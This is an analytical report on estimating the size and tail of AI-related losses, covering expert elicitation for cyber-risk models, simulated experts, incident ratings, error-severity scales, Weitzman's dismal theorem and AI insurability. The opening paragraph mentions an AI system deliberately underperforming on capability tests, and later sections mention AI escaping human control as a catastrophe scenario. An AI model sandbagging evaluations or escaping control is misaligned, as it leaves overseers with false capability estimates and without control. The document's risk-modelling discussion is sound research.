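An estimate of an AI system's capability can be too low if testers fail to bring out everything the system can do, or if the system deliberately performs badly. Every factor that depends on the test result will then be too low as well. Murray and colleagues call this a massive common cause of underestimation across all their risk models. They expect that the probability of such a failure would be the most influential parameter if they included it, but for now the models take the test results as accurate.

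Estimating the dependency between every pair of parameters would take experts a lot of time. Jackson and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so five parameters have ten pairs and ten have 45. The one SaferAI model that human experts worked on has ten factors, each estimated at five levels of difficulty, which requires 50 estimates per expert in each of two rounds. Asking about every pair once would add 45 questions, and people find correlations harder to judge than ranges.

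Jackson and colleagues add that the extra parameters may be too uncertain to be worth including. This is a reasonable argument for a small model, but assuming independence is still not a neutral choice when a model multiplies its factors. A modeler who can't estimate the correlations can at least run the model with a few plausible values.

### Human and simulated experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. For the other eight models, the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate estimates in the roles of five invented specialists. One human expert then checked these estimates for implausible values.

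The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model so that they could compare the two groups:

| | Human experts | Simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | | Within 6% of the humans' on average, never more than 15% away |
| Quantities, such as attackers or damage | Disagreement grows as the AI becomes more capable | Often lower than the humans', by up to 70% |
| Increase in total risk | Much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten | Smaller |
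| Tail of total risk | Heavier at each higher level of AI | No clear pattern |

To compare tails, Murray and colleagues subtracted the median from each distribution and divided by the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles. This removes differences in scale and shows how far the extremes lie from the middle. The tail of the human experts' distribution grew heavier with each level of AI, which makes sense because nobody had yet observed a system at the highest level. The simulated experts' uncertainty was similar at all three levels and lowest for the AI of 2025.

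The researchers use "heavy-tailed" loosely, since the combined distribution, like every PERT, has a maximum. Its long tail may come largely from disagreement among the experts. Each of the nine experts supplies 11% of the runs, so the highest 5% of results could all come from one person. Suppose eight experts put the expected yearly damage between $50 million and $150 million, averaging $100 million, and the ninth puts it at $2 billion. The mean is then about $310 million, well above the 75th percentile. The researchers also found a mean above the 75th percentile in the human results.

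An outlying expert may be right, and dropping that expert would hide real uncertainty. The researchers calculated a rank correlation for each expert to test whether those furthest from the group also gave the widest ranges. The correlations were between 0.08 and 0.80 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were far from the consensus without seeming to allow for it.

Simulated experts are cheap and can answer thousands of questions, but their estimates have narrow tails, which is a problem for the eight models that depend on them. The five experts are also characters played by one language model, so they are likely to share its mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the experts' close agreement may reflect a lack of diversity.

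The simulated experts' ranges affected whether AI appeared to raise or lower risk. In two models, espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected damage was lower with 2025 AI than with no useful AI, partly because the simulated experts thought clumsy tools might hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often replaced the wide, skewed ranges of the no-AI estimates with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the averages.

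Modelled risk can fall even if the expert's best guess doesn't change. A PERT distribution for damage with a mode of $10 million, a minimum near zero and a maximum of $200 million has a mean of about $40 million. If the limits narrow to $5 million and $15 million, the mean falls by about three-quarters, to $10 million. The reported fall in risk is therefore weak evidence that AI made these attackers less dangerous.

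### What the sensitivity tests hold fixed

Murray and colleagues tested which of the four factors contributes most to the uncertainty in total damage. They used Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the distribution of total damage changes once one factor is known. All four factors contributed to a similar degree.

The test assumes the beta and PERT shapes, which may partly explain this result. A standard PERT that starts at zero or above can't have a coefficient of variation over 0.85, so for any one expert, damage can't vary much more than the number of attackers does. With the lognormal in the running example, whose coefficient is 2.5, damage could easily dominate. Repeating the test with a lognormal for damage would show how much of the finding depends on the PERT.

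In an earlier check of the estimates without AI, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert a model with 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and warned that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three, although the two that the researchers had raised, one of them from 50% to 85%, seemed only "a little high". The experiment suggests that a reviewer can notice large errors in probabilities, but it did not test the damage estimates, where an error in the tail would be much harder to see.

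Jackson and colleagues warn that when data are scarce, sensitivity tests may show a model's conclusions changing across plausible inputs. They suggest checking whether the most important factors keep the same ranking when different experts supply the estimates. A stable ranking would show that the model is consistent, but not that it is right, because every version could omit the same tail of the loss curve.

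### Are the estimates lower bounds?

Participants in the workshop suggested that many current methods may give only lower bounds on risk, because each covers only some of the possible scenarios. SaferAI's lists of attackers, targets and attack types allow 560 combinations, from which the researchers chose nine scenarios. Many of the rest are unrealistic or near-duplicates, so the nine cover far more than a sixtieth of the risk. But the researchers favoured kinds of attack that have been common in the past, and they say their approach can't handle entirely new ones.

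Missing scenarios make the total too low, but the estimate for a single scenario could be too high. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use everything the AI is capable of, without effective safeguards, and don't model how defenders would respond. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Leaving out the tail and the correlations probably lowers them, and nobody has measured which effects are larger. The sum of the nine models is therefore incomplete, but it isn't a proven minimum.

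Some other proposals avoid choosing a severity distribution. According to Murray and colleagues, a 2025 framework by Wisakanto and colleagues places likelihood and harm in bands spanning orders of magnitude and combines them in a ten-level matrix. The wide bands reflect how little anyone knows, but the matrix brings back the difficulty of adding up coloured cells. A 2026 framework by some of the workshop paper's writers uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, to estimate whether a cyber threat crosses a threshold set by policy.

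A network with a yes-or-no outcome doesn't need to model the tail beyond the threshold, but it can't show how far the harm might exceed that threshold. It can represent dependencies directly, though Jackson and colleagues note that its probability tables can grow exponentially. For example, a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities unless the modeler simplifies the relationship.

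### AI incidents rated from 0 to 5

A better severity distribution would need records of AI losses in money, but the largest collections of AI incidents don't provide them in a usable form. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, as of June 2026. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, including financial harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred effects.

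For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have a rating of 5, so severe cases make up about one in 150 recorded incidents. But the ratings only rank incidents by severity, and Giudici and colleagues stress that the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5.

The ratings can't determine the tail unless they are matched to amounts of money. Suppose an analyst assumes that financial losses follow a power law and assigns a minimum loss to each rating. If the minimum for a 5 is 100 times the minimum for a 1, the counts, including the ten incidents at the top of the scale, imply a tail index just above 1 and a finite mean loss. If it is 10,000 times as large, the same counts imply an index of about 0.5 and an infinite mean.

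Summary statistics for such ratings are also easy to misread. Giudici and colleagues calculate how concentrated the ratings are for each kind of harm, and environmental harm has the highest index, 0.461. This means that most incidents share the same rating, whereas high concentration in a set of losses usually means that a few disasters account for most of the total. The index would be 0.462 if every incident had an identical rating for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Almost all the ratings for environmental harm are at the low end.

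The researchers suggest that highly concentrated harms may deserve closer attention, but caution that the index doesn't measure their severity. An analyst looking for heavy tails should instead count the incidents with high ratings.

Even records of losses in money would have gaps. Participants in the workshop run by Jackson and colleagues worried about which incidents get reported, and noted that sources differ widely on how much damage an incident caused. It is also hard to tell how much of the damage AI caused. As attackers adopt AI for routine work, fewer attacks without it will be available for comparison.

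### Language-model errors on a bounded scale

Researchers can measure the severity of AI errors more systematically in a laboratory. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) put 10,000 factual questions to each of 21 language models with public weights. Other language models scored every answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication) in half-point steps, and human raters checked a sample.

Wang borrowed a measure from earthquake science, the slope b. With each additional point of severity, the number of errors at least that severe falls by a factor of 10^b, so a small b means that severe errors are relatively common. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of questions, but DeepSeek's slope was 0.655, which makes errors 4.5 times rarer with each point of severity, while Ministral's was 1.122, which makes them 13 times rarer. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had similar error rates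 but clearly different slopes.

This is good evidence that the number of errors doesn't determine how severe they are. It is tempting to go further and use b as the tail index of a loss distribution. With earthquakes, each step in magnitude multiplies the energy released by a fixed factor, so a straight line on the magnitude scale is a power law in energy. An analyst could make the same assumption about errors, but would have to choose the factor:

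| Harm multiplied by, for each point | Tail index, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tail index, Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The factor determines whether both models, one or neither would have a finite mean loss. The scores don't support one row over another. The harm from an error also depends on what people do with the answer. A lawyer who checks an invented court ruling prevents most of the harm it would otherwise do.

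The scale also stops at 4, so a fabrication that misleads one reader and one that bankrupts a company could both receive the top score. The data therefore can't show whether the tail is unbounded. Wang uses "heavy-tailed" only for scores whose frequency falls more slowly than an exponential within the scale. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 language models, a truncated power law for four and an exponential for four. Neither a pure power law nor a lognormal fitted best for any model.

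Even within the severity scale, predicting severe errors from mild conditions was difficult. Wang fitted the slope to errors on easy questions and used it to predict how many errors would score 3 or more on hard questions. The predictions were too low by more than a factor of 1.5 for 17 of the 21 language models. The average slope was almost the same for easy and hard questions, at 0.92 and 0.96, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity.

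An analyst could make the same mistake with AI losses by estimating a tail from routine uses and applying it to more demanding ones. The tail index might be the same for both, but if losses were more frequent in the demanding uses, the simulated curve would be too low at every loss amount.

The slopes also depend on the number of levels in the rating scale. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the new ranking of language models correlated at only 0.16 with the original. The incident tracker has just six levels, so slopes fitted to its ratings could be equally sensitive.

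## When AI losses have no usable upper bound

Ratings of AI incidents stop at 5, but the money lost in an incident has no obvious maximum. Three claims about these losses are easy to confuse: that they are fat-tailed, that their expected value is infinite, and that they have no maximum. A loss with an infinite expected value can't have a maximum, but the lognormal distribution has no maximum and still has a finite expected value.

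Each claim also needs different evidence. To show that losses are fat-tailed, a researcher needs many large losses, spread over several orders of magnitude, that fit a power law better than a lognormal. The mean is infinite only if the index is 1 or less and the power law continues forever, and no finite set of records can show that it does. Records also can't show that losses have no maximum, because the largest recorded loss is always finite, so that claim has to rest on an argument about what AI could destroy.

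### Which claim fits which risk

Losses from failures of individual AI products could plausibly have a fat tail, and insurers will eventually have enough claims to test for one. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect that some lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. These losses have practical limits, such as what a court will award or the defendant can pay.

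When many firms rely on the same model, an analyst can estimate the maximum loss from its failure as roughly the number of customers times the most each could lose. That maximum may be very large, since three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. But the loss curve is more likely to have a step, like the $5 billion shared failure in the earlier example, than a smooth power-law tail, so the probability of that step matters more than any tail index.

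Only societal catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control, have no usable upper bound on losses. The losses do have a limit, but it is too high and too uncertain to constrain the estimate much. There are also no records of such events, so a fat tail here is an assumption.

### The dismal theorem

Climate economists have already argued about how to value a catastrophe without a clear limit. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called the dismal theorem. It concerns consumption, meaning what people have to live on after any climate damage, with today's level set to 1. The argument has four steps:

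1. The logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution whose standard deviation, s, is unknown.
2. The analyst estimates s from n observations and a prior proportional to 1/s^k, then averages over the values it might have. As with the log-t distribution, averaging fattens the tail. The density of the logarithm now falls only like a power, with exponent n + k.
3. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In the standard formula its value is C^(−eta), where C is consumption and eta measures risk aversion. If eta is 2, a 90% fall in consumption makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable, and a 99% fall makes it 10,000 times as valuable.
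4. The analyst multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the results. Each further tenfold fall in consumption multiplies the value by 100, while the density shrinks by a factor that gets closer and closer to 1. The total is infinite.

Taken literally, this infinite value means that society should give up almost everything it has today to secure a little more consumption in the future. More data don't make the value finite, and the same is true of the mean of the predictive distribution.

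Nobody in this model can lose more than 100% of consumption, but that limit does not remove the infinity, which comes from the value people place on what they lose.

Weitzman makes the infinite answer finite by setting a floor under consumption. The height of the floor depends on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction, which is the society-wide version of the value economists put on a human life. His theorem is that the answer grows without limit as the floor approaches zero, however many observations the analyst has. Weitzman thinks debating the infinity misses the point, because the finite answer still depends on a number nobody knows. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

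### The replies of Nordhaus and Pindyck

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that a fat tail makes the expected value infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. In a simplified model where consumption itself has a power-law tail near zero, Nordhaus finds that this requires risk aversion to exceed one plus the Pareto exponent.

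Nordhaus then estimated the exponent from ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was about 4.2 for all the large falls and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Nordhaus concluded that with an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because the exponent Nordhaus estimated is the ordinary tail index, for which the threshold for risk aversion is the index itself, not the index plus one. His estimate of 2.4 falls inside the range of 1.5 to 4 that economists commonly use for risk aversion. But the estimate has a standard error of 0.75, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. National disasters are also an imperfect guide to global ones, because a ruined country can still get aid and goods from elsewhere.

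Nordhaus's stronger objection is that the formula for value treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. This implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth is one in 10^20. But real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, makes a similar objection and works out what follows if the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising at some point. Pindyck compares two distributions for warming, a thin-tailed exponential and a Pareto with an index of 4/3. Both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. Consumption is 1/(1 + T), where T is the warming in degrees, and risk aversion is 2. The table applies Pindyck's formulas to different stopping points:

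| Fall in consumption at which the value stops rising | Expected value of an extra unit, thin tail | Expected value of an extra unit, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13.0 | 298 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a low enough stopping point, the thin tail justifies more spending on prevention than the fat one, because it gives moderate warming a higher probability. Pindyck concludes that whether the tail is fat or thin doesn't by itself determine how much to spend. The table also supports Weitzman, though. Under the thin tail, the stopping point hardly matters beyond 90%. Under the fat tail, moving it from 99% to 99.9% makes the answer almost five times as large. (In this model a 99% fall would take 99°C of warming, so the lower rows illustrate the mathematics rather than the climate.)

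Weitzman, Nordhaus and Pindyck agree that a bound makes the expected loss finite, but they disagree about how much of the problem that solves. Pindyck's position is more useful if people can agree roughly where the bound lies, and Weitzman's is the better warning if they can't.

### There is only so much to lose

The world contains a finite amount of property and a finite number of people, so the mean loss must be finite, but the limit is hard to put in dollars. The world produces roughly $100 trillion a year. Weitzman values a human life at about 100 times a person's annual consumption, which would put everyone's lives at about $10 quadrillion. He also tries a value of 1,000 times annual consumption for civilisation as a whole, or about $100 quadrillion. Pindyck would allow a further multiple for the loss of future generations.

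These limits differ by a factor of 1,000. With an alpha of 0.7, the running example's mean loss is about $1.1 billion under the lowest limit, $4.2 billion under the middle one and $8.4 billion under the highest. The lognormal's mean is the same under all three limits.

The probability of reaching the limit matters as much as the limit. A $10 quadrillion loss would add $10 million to the mean loss if it occurred in one incident in a billion, and $10 billion if it occurred in one in a million. The expert's 90% range is compatible with both probabilities.

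Some limits apply to the wrong party or the wrong quantity. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that an expected government bailout, like a cap at the firm's equity, limits only an AI developer's own losses. Nordhaus used ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Weitzman had already argued that a limit on temperature would not help much, because nobody knows how much damage extreme temperatures would do. Similarly, a limit on how many computers an AI system could take over would not limit the harm it could do with them.

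Limiting how bad an outcome can be for each person may not be enough either. Millner shows that some standard ways of combining individual preferences lead a society to treat a catastrophe as infinitely bad even when no individual does. His alternative, which draws on population ethics, gives catastrophes less weight. Choosing between these approaches is an ethical decision that loss data cannot inform.

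### Extinction as a separate event

A modeler could treat human extinction as the maximum loss on the curve, and the tail index, alpha, would then determine the probability of extinction. In the running example, with a limit of $10 quadrillion, an incident's chance of reaching the limit is one in 8 million if alpha is 0.7, one in 2 billion if alpha is 1, and one in 20 trillion if alpha is 1.5. Analysts estimate such indices from data breaches and bank fraud, which provide no evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

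On a smooth loss curve, the largest losses are bigger versions of the smaller ones, but extinction would probably happen differently. Weitzman quotes the judge Richard Posner, who defines a catastrophe as a harm so great and sudden that it seems "discontinuous with the flow of events that preceded it". Expressing extinction in dollars also makes little sense, since nobody would be left to pay or receive them. Millner notes that the standard formulas for social welfare are poorly suited to catastrophes that change the size of the population.

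The alternative is to give extinction its own yearly probability and report it beside the loss curve, which then covers only the years in which people survive. Weitzman's own numerical example takes this approach. Suppose a catastrophe that ends all life has probability q, and society values its survival at V times its consumption. With a risk aversion of 2, Weitzman's assumptions imply that society would give up this share of its consumption to remove the risk:

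- share = V × q / (1 + V × q)

| Probability of the catastrophe | V = 100 | V = 1,000 | V = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |

Weitzman gives the middle figure in the bottom row, 83%. The table's figures still range from almost nothing to almost everything, so separating extinction doesn't make the decision easy. But this approach doesn't require a tail index, so people who disagree can argue about two numbers with clear meanings instead of the shape of a curve fitted to much smaller losses. Pindyck similarly concludes that a small but significant probability of catastrophe, and a large benefit from preventing it, can justify acting on climate change without any argument about fat tails.

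Society also can't decide how much to spend on each catastrophe separately. Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of national income if it were the only one. Spending that much on all of them would take 120% of national income. Weitzman's list of comparable threats includes pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems", and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement".

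The main weakness of a separate probability for extinction is that there is no record of past extinctions to check it against, so an expert could be wrong by several orders of magnitude and never find out. Treating extinction separately could also lead a modeler to neglect disasters just short of it. An AI system that escapes control and kills a million people might start out much like one that kills everyone, so evidence that makes the first more likely should also raise the probability of the second, even if the model treats them separately.

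### What insurers will cover

Insurers need to know the maximum loss more than most modelers do, because they have to hold enough capital to pay it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) uses six criteria for whether private insurers can cover a risk, including that the maximum possible loss is bounded and that losses are independent enough to average out.

A policy limit satisfies the first criterion for a single contract, but losses from a shared AI model don't meet the second. Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that dependence on a few models is the only new obstacle to insuring AI. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same point to the Financial Times. Insurers may be able to absorb one firm's very large loss, but they can't readily price a model provider's mistake that causes losses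 at many firms.

Trout and colleagues divide catastrophes by size:

| Size of loss | Private insurance | Comparable event |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions to $50 billion | Limited, and under strain in the tens of billions | The 2024 CrowdStrike software outage |
| More than $50 billion | Almost none | The September 11 attacks, at about $150 billion, and COVID-19, at about $20 trillion in the US |
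| Human extinction | None from any institution | None |

The $50 billion threshold is a rule of thumb for how much insurers can pay, and AI losses don't necessarily behave differently above it. For larger losses, Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers insure one another through a mutual, with governments covering the rest. US nuclear power has a similar arrangement. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the industry pays up to about $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the remainder.

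Trout and colleagues also see signs that the tail is getting fatter. Incidents appear to be growing more slowly than AI use, but the worst ones are becoming more expensive. In 2022 the notable case was an airline's chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, alleging that false AI-generated claims had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. They warn that if the tail is heavy enough, each new policy adds more exposure to catastrophe than its premium can cover.

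The growth in losses across the examples is weak evidence about the shape of the tail, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents even if the distribution stays the same. The index of incidents almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. With an alpha of 1, that alone would make the year's largest loss about four times as large. The losses in the examples grew by far more than that, but a few well-known cases can't show how the whole distribution has changed.

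The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company would benefit if more firms bought AI insurance, and several of Trout's co-authors work for insurers or brokers. These interests are a reason for particular caution about the company's estimate that around $200 billion of US economic output over a decade depends on insurers supporting AI. The conclusion that private insurers can't cover the largest losses is less obviously self-serving, and it fits the criteria used by Leung and colleagues.

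Insurers are starting to remove AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, has issued clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has filed its own exclusion. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that begin with a failure at a model provider. An analyst who caps a firm's losses because the firm is insured should check whether the policy still covers AI, since otherwise the firm bears the tail losses itself.

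### Outputs that don't depend on the limit

Nordhaus suggests a test that works for any simulated curve. The analyst repeats the calculation with rarer and rarer events included and checks whether the answer converges. The next table compares results for the running example under four tails with no maximum: the lognormal and three Pareto tails, with alphas of 1.5, 1 and 0.7.

| Output | Lowest | Highest |
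|---|---|---|
| Median loss, given an incident | $10 million | $10 million |
| Yearly chance of losing more than $100 million | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Yearly chance of losing more than $1 billion | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 99.9th percentile, given an incident | $756 million | $27 billion |
| Expected yearly loss | $2.7 million | Infinite |

The first two rows are usable because they come directly from the expert, although they are only as good as the expert's range. The chance of losing more than $1 billion is usable if the lowest and highest figures lead to the same decision, as they do for a board with a limit of 0.5%. For a board with a limit of 0.1%, the highest figure is right at the limit. The 99.9th percentile and the expected loss mostly reflect the analyst's choice of tail, so a firm shouldn't use either to set a budget or a premium.

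Comparisons between precautions can be stable even when the expected loss is not. Halving the chance of an incident is better than cutting it by a third, whatever the tail. Nordhaus adds that the worst outcomes may not affect a decision if no available policy can prevent them. Suppose a precaution prevents every incident that would cost less than $1 billion but does nothing about larger ones. It saves an average of $2.6 million to $2.8 million a year under all four tails, including the two with an infinite mean. The average savings from a precaution aimed at the larger incidents depend heavily on the tail.
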